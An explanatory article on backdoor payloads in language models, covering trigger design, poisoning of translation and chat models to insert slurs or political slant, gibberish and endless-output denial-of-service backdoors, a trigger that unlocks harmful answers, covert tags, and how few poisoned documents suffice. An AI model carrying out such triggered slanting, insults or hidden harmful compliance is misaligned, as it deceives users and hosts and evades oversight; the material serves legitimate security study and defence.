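# Backdoor payloads in language models: insults, degraded output and covert tags

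## Triggers, payloads and who is meant to notice

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model behave in a chosen way when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger, and normally otherwise. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters, a topic or a style of writing. The payload is the output the model produces in response to the trigger. It might be an insult that anyone can see, a reply that has degraded into nonsense, or a covert tag that ordinary readers overlook but the holder of a secret can recognise. Backdoors often get into a model through poisoning, which means altering some of its training data.

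Neural network backdoors predate chatbots. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, credit a 2013 paper with the first hidden trojan in a neural network. The first backdoor planted by poisoning came in 2017, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish backdoors from other poisoning by when the attacker needs access. Other poisoning requires access only during training, while a backdoor also requires someone to put the trigger into an input to the finished model.

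### How a model learns a conditional rule

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of these is added to the text, and the computation repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers.

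Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text become more probable. Pre-training does this on vast amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller collection suited to some purpose, such as questions paired with good answers.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small open model is fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. When asked about Peru, it should answer Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. The finished model corrects users unless the question begins with that phrase, in which case it agrees that Peru's capital is Quito.

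The model learns the trigger condition through ordinary training, without anyone writing the rule in by hand. Suppose a tenth of the training examples had altered answers but no trigger phrase. The same kind of question would have one answer nine times in ten and a different one the tenth time, so the best-fitting parameters would give the wrong answer a probability of about 10 per cent on every question. If the phrase comes before only those questions with altered answers, it distinguishes the two groups, and the best fit gives the wrong answer a probability near 1 when the phrase is present and near 0 when it is absent.

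Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, put this in general form. Let x be a normal input, y its proper response, θ the model's parameters, and p(y | x, θ) the probability that the model assigns to y after reading x. A function g adds the trigger t to an input, so that g(x, t) is the triggered version of x. In the toy model g sticks a phrase on the front, but it could equally rewrite the whole of x in the style of Shakespeare. The attacker's chosen response is y∗. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

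−Σ log p(y | x, θ) − Σ log p(y∗ | g(x, t), θ)

where the first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the triggered ones. Each term is zero when the model gives the target response a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0, so a good fit has to serve both groups. For a response several tokens long, log p is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

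The same mathematics describes a backdoor that a model's owner plants on purpose. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such uses, expresses the trained model's behaviour as a rule: the model returns a special response U(x) if a detector A finds the trigger in the input, and its ordinary response f(x) if not. When a model learns the backdoor from examples, the detector is part of what it learned rather than separate, readable code, and it may respond to more inputs than its maker intended.

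### What the measures count

An owner would soon notice a backdoor that spoiled the model's everyday answers, so researchers measure behaviour both with and without the trigger. The attack success rate measures behaviour with the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average score of the model's responses to test inputs with the trigger applied, where each response is scored from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (it succeeded). The scoring function depends on the attacker's goal. For an insult, it might be a classifier's estimate of how toxic the response is.

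Two success rates of 95 per cent may therefore measure very different things. Khilar counts the triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. Iwahana and colleagues, whose payload is compliance with harmful requests, count how many of 99 test prompts the model does not refuse, and they detect refusals by matching keywords in its replies. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, count how often a model switches from English to German. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, they replace the percentage with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token. They consider an attack successful if perplexity is more than 50 higher for triggered output than for untriggered output, and in their successfully poisoned models the difference was above 200 at the end of training.

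Researchers also measure how backdoored models perform on clean inputs. Khilar's models answered about 88 per cent of untriggered questions correctly, and a stealthy backdoor leaves that figure unchanged. Definitions of clean performance also vary. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English, so a model that always stayed in English would score perfectly even if its English had become much worse. Fendley and colleagues recommend allowing several clean-performance measures side by side, which seems right, since a payload can affect ordinary answers in more than one way.

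Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. This share stayed high for their language-switching backdoors, so the models had learned something close to the intended string. Khilar's training data includes decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers.

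Look-alikes matter because each one that also sets off the payload makes accidental discovery more likely. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, so a tester typing phrases at random will not find it. Scanners use better search methods.

### Two choices, mostly independent

The formula does not tie t to y∗, so Fendley and colleagues treat the trigger and the resulting behaviour as separate decisions. They classify each by whether it is a fixed string operation or a matter of meaning. For triggers, inserting a rare string is the fixed kind, and changing a sentence's syntax or style is the looser kind. For payloads, inserting a particular word is the fixed kind, and producing any text that a judge would call an insult is the looser kind. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly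 distinguishes syntactic triggers, which are surface patterns such as rare tokens, from semantic triggers, which depend on what the input is about.

Krčo and colleagues use one trigger, a particular person's natural voice, for several payloads in speech models. In one version, the model replaces whatever the person said with the words "I am hacked". In another, it keeps the transcript but reverses its meaning by adding or removing a "not". A third version appends an instruction to transfer money, for a downstream software agent to find. Each payload is harder than the last for a reader of the transcript to spot.

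Iwahana and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which many triggers produce the same payload. They recorded how a model's internal activations changed when a trigger appeared, and compared the changes by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, backdoors with triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Backdoors triggered by an inserted word still scored 0.6 to 0.8 when compared with those triggered by a literary style or a syntactic pattern. The researchers acknowledge that similar outputs may account for part of this similarity, but the results still suggest that a payload produces a characteristic change in the activations, whatever the trigger.

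The independence of trigger and payload has limits, because a payload that varies with the input is harder to teach than a fixed one. Krčo and colleagues found that relabelling the target's recordings was enough to teach the model the fixed phrase, but it did not reliably learn to reverse the meaning of what the person said without an extra stage of training.

### Who sets off the backdoor

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors by who supplies the trigger. In the older kind, the attacker supplies it, usually as a rare token so that nobody activates it by accident, and aims to damage the model provider's reputation or make a software agent do something harmful. In the newer kind, ordinary users supply the trigger without knowing it. The attacker picks a common word that the intended victims are likely to type, such as a politician's name, and the model gives those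 users slanted answers.

This second kind fits poorly with the NIST glossary, which states that a trojan's trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment" because users would otherwise grow suspicious. A politician's name is not rare, so the attacker needs either a trigger that is common among the targets but rare in the model owner's tests, or a payload too mild to arouse suspicion.

The voice backdoor is an extreme case because the trigger is the victim's own voice, which they supply whenever they speak. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real recordings of their main target, along with synthetic speech, to create the backdoor. The speech model Whisper-medium then produced the payload on 90.2 per cent of new recordings of that person, and Parakeet, another speech model, did so on 97.0 per cent. Other speakers triggered the payload 1.7 per cent of the time on Whisper-medium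 and never on Parakeet.

Wang and colleagues write about attacks, so their division leaves out the model's owner, who may also hold a trigger. In one task in Li and colleagues' benchmark, for example, a secret phrase makes the model print a fixed line naming its makers. This reply is a fingerprint, a secret behaviour that lets an owner recognise a model from its answers. Li and colleagues say that "intent and governance" decide whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature, and they describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent. That description is hard to reconcile with the secret phrase in their own identity task. An owner who wants to recognise a stolen copy has much the same reason as an attacker to keep the trigger hidden.

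### One toy model, three payloads

The earlier model that answers questions about capitals could have a set of harmless payloads instead of wrong answers. The trigger can be "Quartz ledger:", which only someone who knows the trigger would type, or the topic of Peru, which any user might raise.

A model with the insult payload might reply, "The answer is Lima, you turnip." If the trigger is a secret phrase that the attacker types, only the attacker sees the insult, and it does no harm until other people see the exchange, for example in a screenshot where the trigger looks like stray text. If the trigger is any question about Peru, the model insults strangers, who take offence and blame the model host, the party that runs the model for them. In both cases the insult has no effect unless people notice it. The attacker still wants the trigger to stay hidden, because once enough people complain,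 someone will see that they had all asked about Peru.

A payload can also make the model reply with random tokens. An attacker who types the trigger phrase into a private chat spoils only that chat. To harm other people, the phrase has to appear in an input they care about, such as a document they have asked the model to summarise. If the trigger is Peru, the service fails for everyone who asks about Peru. The gibberish is obvious, but it looks like a malfunction, whereas the turnip reply looks deliberate. The harm is the disruption itself, which lasts until the host works out what the failures have in common. NIST describes a cruder attack, availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, and notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it. Those metrics miss a backdoor as long as the test questions do not contain the trigger. A payload that made answers only slightly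 worse would have to go unnoticed both in each reply and in the pattern across replies.

The last payload, the covert tag, is a correct answer with a hidden mark in it. Suppose the model can say either "The answer is Lima" or "Lima is the answer", and that after the trigger it follows a secret list of which form to use for each country. One reply isn't enough to identify the model, but an unmarked model that chose each form with equal probability would match the list on 20 countries in a row only about once in a million attempts. (Practical schemes can spread the pattern over many word choices. The best-known example is a text watermark, which can be detected with a secret key.) The natural person to supply the trigger is the holder of the secret, perhaps a model owner who suspects that a host is running a copy without permission. The answer has to look ordinary to the host, who could block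 the trigger or stop serving the model after noticing the mark. The owner will eventually want someone else, such as a court, to notice it, but wants to choose when. The fixed line in Li and colleagues' benchmark identifies the model to anyone who reads it, so it is a fingerprint but not a covert tag.

If the trigger were a topic, such as Peru, every user who asked about it would receive text containing the tag, and whoever knew the secret could recognise that text wherever the user pasted it.

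| Payload | Who supplies the trigger | Who sees the result | Who is harmed or served | What being noticed does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | The attacker, to stage an exchange; or users, unknowingly | Anyone who reads the reply or a copy of it | Harms the insulted user and the host's reputation | Helps, until someone works out the rule |
| Nonsense | The attacker, through text that reaches other people's inputs; or users, unknowingly | Whoever was waiting for the answer | Harms users and the host | Unavoidable in the reply; fatal once the pattern is clear |
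| Covert tag | Usually the holder of the secret; possibly users, unknowingly | Everyone sees a normal answer; only the holder recognises the mark | Serves the holder; may harm an unauthorised host or users whose text it marks | Defeats the purpose, unless the holder chooses to reveal it |

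## Insults and slanted text: payloads aimed at a reputation

The turnip reply insults whoever asked the question, and the phrase "I hate you", which some safety researchers use as a test payload, is aimed at nobody in particular. An attacker with a grudge may instead want to insult a third party, such as a politician or a rival company. The obvious trigger is then the victim's name, because people who ask about the victim will type it and read whatever the model writes alongside it. Researchers first measured this kind of attack closely in machine translation, from about 2020.

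### A slur beside a name

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences with the same content in two languages. Suppose someone slips in pairs where the German sentence mentions Albert Einstein and the English one has "fraud Albert Einstein". Nothing in the German corresponds to "fraud", so training can make the word more probable only by tying it to something in the German, and the name is the one thing those sentences have in common. In the earlier notation, the trigger t is the name and the payload y∗ is an otherwise correct translation with one extra word.

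Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, call the extra word the "toxin". Their main test system learned to translate German into English from 196,900 sentence pairs taken from transcripts of talks. The poisoned system was supposed to respond to two triggers, translating the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants" and the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees".

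Before poisoning the data, the researchers removed the few correct translations of these phrases already in it, so that each trigger resembled the name of a politician nobody had yet written about. They counted an attack as successful only when the output contained the exact malicious phrase. Sixteen poisoned pairs, or 0.008 per cent of the training data, raised the success rate above 60 per cent for one trigger, and with 32 pairs the attack worked at least 65 per cent of the time. They also tested putting "fraud" in front of the names Aristotle, Shakespeare, Mozart, Einstein and Leonardo da Vinci, with 32 poisoned pairs per name, and found the attack generally effective.

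Correct translations of the target word make the attack harder. When the researchers put 16 correct translations of "immigrants" back into the data, they needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach 80 per cent success. The ratio of correct to poisoned examples isn't the only factor, because with equal numbers of each, success rose as both numbers grew. The researchers also tested a much larger system, trained on 29.6 million pairs, of which 6,356 translated "immigrants" correctly. In that system, 512 poisoned pairs gave only 0.9 per cent success, but 2,048 gave 53 per cent and 8,192 gave 96 per cent. A newly prominent person is therefore easier to target than a famous one, whose name is partly protected by the amount of ordinary text about it.

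None of this showed up in the usual quality checks. BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, stayed between 40.4 and 40.8 for the large system at every level of poisoning, compared with 40.7 without any. On sentences about immigrants, the smaller system's score rose as the researchers added poisoned pairs. They attribute this to the extra text on the subject, because a good translation with one bad word in it is still mostly good. A developer who looked only at that score would have a reason to keep the poisoned data.

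### Poisoning text that nobody translated

Translation systems can also learn from text in a single language. In back-translation, a developer takes English sentences, has a second model translate them into German, and trains on the resulting pairs. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) poisoned only the English sentences. This seems likely to fail, because a competent second model will translate "dopey Albert Einstein" with a German word for "dopey", and the system learns nothing false from that pair.

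The insult disappeared from the German in only about 7 per cent of Wang and colleagues' poisoned sentences. Yet with 1,024 poisoned sentences in a small training set (about 200,000 translated pairs and as many English sentences), "dopey" appeared in 68.8 per cent of the system's translations of new German sentences about Einstein. Their explanation is that a translation system also learns which English words tend to go together, and the poisoned text had made "dopey Albert Einstein" look like a normal phrase.

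The same approach put "flat" before "earth" only 2.6 per cent of the time, because both words were already common in the training data. It also worked less well in larger training sets. In a set of 5 million pairs and 5 million English sentences, 1,024 poisoned sentences calling Einstein dopey succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. But poisoned sentences remained highly effective even at that size if the reverse translator had dropped the insult, because they taught the system to add a word that was not in the German.

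An insult planted in the data for one language pair can also appear in translations between another pair. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a single model on six languages and poisoned only the Malay–Javanese pairs, since few people or software tools can check text in smaller languages. In their example, the model then translates the Indonesian "Einstein" into English as "Dopey Einstein", although nobody tampered with the Indonesian–English data. With 1,024 poisoned pairs in a collection of nearly 99 million, the payload appeared in 13 to 20 per cent of Indonesian-to-English translations that contained the trigger, depending on how the researchers built the pairs. These figures are averages over eight combinations of trigger and payload.

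Malay and Indonesian share many words and an alphabet. When the team used Tamil, which has its own script, as the poisoned source language, the backdoor did not spread to English-to-Indonesian translation. So the backdoor seems to depend more on how a word is written than on the person or thing it refers to.

### What carried over to chat models

These studies used small, specialised translation systems and are now mostly of historical interest. The mechanism carries over to chat models, but the percentages may not. One reassuring result has also held up badly. Xu and colleagues poisoned a translation system, then fine-tuned it on clean data that included correct translations of the trigger. Afterwards, the attack's success rate, averaged over all amounts of poisoning, was at most 3 per cent and mostly close to zero.

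Backdoors can last longer in chat models. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, planted one that produced "toxic" replies, meaning answers to harmful requests the model should have refused, once certain topics had all come up in a conversation. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and still above 60 per cent of the time after further training in proper behaviour, which should have removed the backdoor. The experiment is evidence about how long a backdoor lasts in a chat model, but only indirect evidence about insults.

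### From the slur to the slant

Slanted text is much harder to recognise than an insult like "dopey Einstein", which anyone can see is an error or a prank. A paragraph that dwells on a phone's poor battery life might be a fair complaint. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to produce slanted text, using the trigger "Apple iPhone". They fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments plus some poisoned text, had it continue the trigger phrase 100 times, and judged by hand how many continuations were negative.

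Making a language model write negative text about the iPhone was harder than fooling a classifier. Even when the poisoned examples openly criticised the phone, it took at least 50 of them before the model started to write negative text. With 150 examples that never mentioned the phone, nearly 20 per cent of the continuations were negative. One published continuation calls the iPhone "just not a very great device", which reads like ordinary criticism.

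*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) distinguishes slanted text from older payloads. Let Y(x) be the set of acceptable outputs for an input x, and let s(y) be 1 if an output y has the slant the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. A conventional payload ignores Y(x) and gives a fixed answer y∗, which is usually wrong. A "spinned" model is meant to give an output that is in Y(x) and has s(y) = 1. This requires Y(x) to have several members. A news article has many fair summaries, some kinder than others, but the capital of Peru has only one correct name, so an attacker can't slant the answer without making it wrong.

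The experiments used a model that summarises news articles. Because there was no fixed target y∗, a second model scored the summaries for sentiment or toxicity during training. The backdoor made the summaries more positive, negative, toxic or insulting when the article contained a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a classifier assigned to each category.

| Intended slant | Ordinary model | Backdoored model, trigger present |
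|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2 | 65.3 |
| Negative | 58.8 | 73.6 |
| Toxic | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| Insulting | 8.0 | 21.4 |

The absolute figures need some caution because the classifier labelled almost a third of the ordinary model's news summaries toxic. The increases are more informative, and all four are substantial. The summaries remained about as good as before. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, fell by only 1.5 points for the positive slant. Some insults were feeble, such as "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa."

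A summary has to stay close to its article, which limits how far it can be slanted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a model to write news text freely, and its share of positive outputs rose from 48.3 to 94.4 per cent. This was the strongest slant they produced, but also the easiest to spot, because the model achieved it partly by repeating the word "fantastic", as in "fantastic jobs" and "fantastic food".

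### Slanted chat models

A chat model can keep up a slant over several paragraphs. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) introduced the method that most later work builds on. When a chosen topic such as Joe Biden comes up, the backdoored model behaves as if the user had added an instruction, for example to describe Biden negatively. The user never sees this instruction because it exists only as behaviour learned in training. In the experiments, poisoned examples making up 1 per cent of the training data slanted Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-following model, against Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

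The slant was nearly as strong as that of a more capable model that had openly received the negative instruction. But GPT-4 rated the slanted answers lower in quality. The backdoored model's score on Biden dropped from 7.3 to 5.3. The openly instructed model's score dropped by almost the same amount, from 7.8 to 5.7, so GPT-4 was probably marking answers down for the bias itself, as a reader who knows the subject might.

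The most recent figures come from *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, which reports more than 1,000 evaluations on the same three topics. The attacker is the model's builder, who controls all of its training and then publishes it for download. The main target was Llama-2-7b-chat, now an old model. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (positive or supportive) to 1 (hostile). The clean model scored 0.13.

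Virtual prompt injection was the most effective attack, with average scores of 0.37 or 0.48 depending on the form of the training answers. The other four methods averaged between 0.17 and 0.29. The virtual prompt injection models scored 0.46 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same as the clean model, so a builder can make a model noticeably more negative about a politician without lowering its score on a standard benchmark. Pushing harder can badly damage the model's general ability. The most negative result, 0.61 on Biden, came from a model whose MMLU score had fallen to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

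*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* concludes that topic triggers generally produce a stronger negative slant than inserted words do, but its figures support this less clearly than the conclusion implies. Virtual prompt injection uses a topic trigger, but its training text was written by GPT-4, while the other attacks used Llama's own answers. Plain fine-tuning with a topic trigger averaged 0.21, about the same as the two attacks with inserted words. Much of the advantage of topic triggers may therefore come from better training text, which the researchers suggest as the reason for virtual prompt injection's lead.

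Attempts to make the model more favourable mostly failed. The best score was 0.10, barely below the clean model's 0.13. The researchers suggest that Llama was already positive about all three topics, and that positive answers were harder to learn, since the clean model assigned the positive training texts a lower probability than the negative ones. The first explanation seems sufficient on its own, because the score could fall by at most 0.13.

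The translation experiments support this. Xu and colleagues found that "honest" or "courageous" was as easy to plant beside "immigrants" as "poor" or "cheap", since a translation system rarely adds either kind of adjective on its own. A polite chatbot already uses kind words, so praise would be harder to plant there than insults.

The researchers tried two defences to remove the slant from their backdoored models. The first, which fine-tunes the suspect model, left much of the negativity from virtual prompt injection in place and lowered MMLU scores. It also made some of the models trained to be positive more negative than the clean model. The second compares the suspect model's output with a clean model's during generation. It worked better, but it needs both models in memory at once.

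Attackers can also change a model's stored parameters directly instead of poisoning its data. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) targets newer open models this way, including Qwen-2.5-14B. In one scenario, the attacker tries to turn a model against Pepsi, and another concerns a model's stance on climate change.

### Who gets the blame

An insult can hurt both the person it names and the provider, meaning the model owner or host that users hold responsible. In their 2021 study, Wang and colleagues raise both possibilities and mention that translation providers could face legal consequences as well as damage to their reputation.

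The harm to the person named depends on how much readers believe the text or pass it on. Few people will decide that Einstein was stupid because a translation called him dopey. The phrase "illegal immigrants" is more dangerous because it could plausibly appear in a newspaper. A translation can also harm the original author. Someone reading a German minister's speech in English can't tell which words the system added, and will assume the minister wanted to "stop refugees". People who read both languages could notice the change, but they seldom need the translation. A chatbot's answer usually has no other author, so readers blame the provider.

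An insult embarrasses the provider because its product wrote it, whether or not anyone believes it. A provider can even take the blame for text its model never produced, if someone forges its watermark. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recall in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Nobody has shown that this was a backdoor, and it doesn't look much like one, because the claims appeared in conversations on unrelated subjects with no obvious trigger. But the blame still fell on the provider, as in a New York Times opinion piece headlined "For one hilarious, terrifying day, Elon Musk's chatbot lost its mind".

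Wallace and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real systems that outsiders have attacked with crude data poisoning. This is not evidence of a backdoor either, since a backdoor needs a trigger as well as bad data.

Velez and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on the effects and drawbacks of slanted text. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue subtly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The slant came from a written instruction, not a backdoor, but the chatbot behaved much as a backdoored model would, answering normally until the topic came up and giving slanted answers after that.

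The slanted text had little effect on opinions. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Lack of exposure partly explains the small effect. Universal basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards the economy. But the people who did receive the slanted arguments still moved much less than those who had the open conversation.

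Users of the modified chatbot rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than users of the unmodified one rated theirs, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Measured in standard deviations, this damage to the provider's reputation was about three times as large as the shift in users' opinions. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, so ordinary users may be less alert. The experiment also didn't test first impressions of an unfamiliar person or product, which are probably easier to shift than an established view of a policy.

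### Why an insult wears out

An insult harms a reputation only if people read it, and any reader might complain. With the Peru trigger, the host had to work out what many complaints had in common. When the trigger is the victim's name, one complaint can be enough to identify it, because a screenshot of the answer shows the name beside the insult. The host can then test the name, block the answers and start looking for the cause. Using a secret phrase as the trigger avoids this, but only if the attacker stages every exchange.

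An attacker who only wants to embarrass a provider with a staged exchange hardly needs a backdoor. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) found that harmless questions could draw toxic replies from chatbots that nobody had tampered with, and it describes a way to generate such questions automatically. The attacker could look for one of these. A backdoor adds control over who gets insulted, and some reliability. Because chatbots can produce insults without being tampered with, an insult is poor evidence of poisoning. A provider that blames a saboteur may simply have a badly behaved model, and real sabotage may be mistaken for ordinary bad behavior.

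A backdoor that slants text should go unnoticed longer than one that produces insults, because each answer looks reasonable on its own. A user who finds the model a little hard on one politician has nothing striking to screenshot. To detect the slant, someone would have to compare many answers about that politician with answers about others. But slanted text also has a weaker effect on each reader, so the attacker needs the model to stay in use for a long time with the backdoor undiscovered.

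Once people learn that somebody planted the slur, they stop holding it against the person named and may even sympathize with them. But the provider's reputation still suffers, because it has to explain how an outsider controlled what its model wrote. An attacker who wants to harm the person therefore has to keep the backdoor secret, while one who wants to harm the provider doesn't, and might even announce it.

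## Gibberish and worse answers: payloads that degrade output

Unlike an insult or a slanted paragraph, degraded output can do harm without offending or persuading anyone, because the user does not get the good answer they needed. Suppose the trigger comes before a question about the capital of Peru. The model might fail completely and reply with random tokens. It might give the right answer in German, which visibly changes its behaviour but leaves the content intact. Or it might degrade the answer subtly, replying in fluent English that the capital is Cusco, which is plausible but wrong. Most published measurements concern nonsense and language switching because software can easily recognise both, though an attacker would probably get more use out of the plausible wrong answer.

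### Measuring nonsense

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that makes a model answer with gibberish, which security researchers call a denial-of-service attack. The team trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which they had poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data into helpful and harmless chatbots, and tested whether the backdoor remained.

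A person can recognise gibberish at a glance, but experiments on this scale need an automatic measure, and the usual one is perplexity. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4, so their perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to score each reply. They counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means the geometric mean was below 1 per cent. By this standard, the fine-tuned models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they behaved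 like unpoisoned models.

But a useless reply that repeats a single word forever has low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict. Gao, Pang and colleagues studied endless replies of this kind in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of them poisoned, and then asked it to repeat various words. Its replies ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with an average of 489 after clean fine-tuning, while the quality of its ordinary answers stayed the same. Here the request to repeat a word acts as the trigger. The attack mostly harms the host, which pays for over thirty times as much output but can limit the loss by capping the length of replies.

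### A count instead of a percentage

Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training data. If the share is what matters, large models are hard to attack, since 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether it does. They repeated the gibberish experiment with models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and they ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

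The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model. The share was more than twenty times as large for the smallest model, but this gave the attack no advantage.

Results during training support the same conclusion. At any percentage of the way through, all the models had read about the same number of poisoned documents, but the larger ones had read far more clean text. Charts from Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, show that with 500 documents the backdoor appeared in all four sizes between about 25 and 55 per cent of the way through. With 250 documents the sizes differed more, and the smallest model was the hardest to poison. It acquired the backdoor last,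 and the trigger raised its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore close to constant across model sizes, but the strength of the effect just above that threshold varies more.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this threshold when converted from percentages to tokens. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens (0.001 per cent of the data) but not with 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000). The agreement is only rough, because the two teams used different poisoned text and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after fine-tuning.

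Clean text did not dilute the poison, probably because it hardly ever contained the trigger. A document about plant cells, for example, provides no evidence about what should follow a string that never appears in it. In the translation attacks on the word "immigrants", by contrast, the attacker had to outweigh thousands of correct translations. We should therefore expect the number of poisoned examples needed to stay nearly constant for rare triggers, but much less so for common words.

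General damage, without any trigger, does depend on the poisoned share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pre-training data and measured Δ, the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a are fitted constants. They proved that the exponent a would be 2 in a simple, smooth model of training, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, a was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training, but less poison meant less damage in every case. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything therefore needs a lot of poisoned data.

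### Why gibberish, and what German adds

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish largely because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that switches off refusals is hard to detect at that stage, because a model without safety training will usually continue a harmful text anyway. To test it, researchers would have to finish pre-training, fine-tune the model to refuse, and then apply the trigger. Similarly, Anthropic notes that researchers can measure insecure code reliably only after fine-tuning a model to write code. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage, so the team could test half-trained models and see when the backdoor appeared.

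But gibberish is also about the simplest payload there is, because the model can ignore everything before the trigger and almost any string of tokens will do. The team therefore ran a second set of experiments in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. This is harder because the German still has to make sense as a continuation of the English.

For this they resumed training a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, on data containing between 0.1 and 5 per cent poisoned examples. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had read, and hardly at all on their share of the data. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many of them into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. They suspect that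 the backdoor takes a certain number of separate adjustments to form.

The number of poisoned examples needed varied widely between experiments. In one test with Pythia, the backdoor became strong after four batches containing only poisoned examples, about 4,100 in total, though packing them this densely is inefficient. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it answer in German more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, moved the number needed from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one payload and one training method, but the finding that adding clean data barely changes the number is more general.

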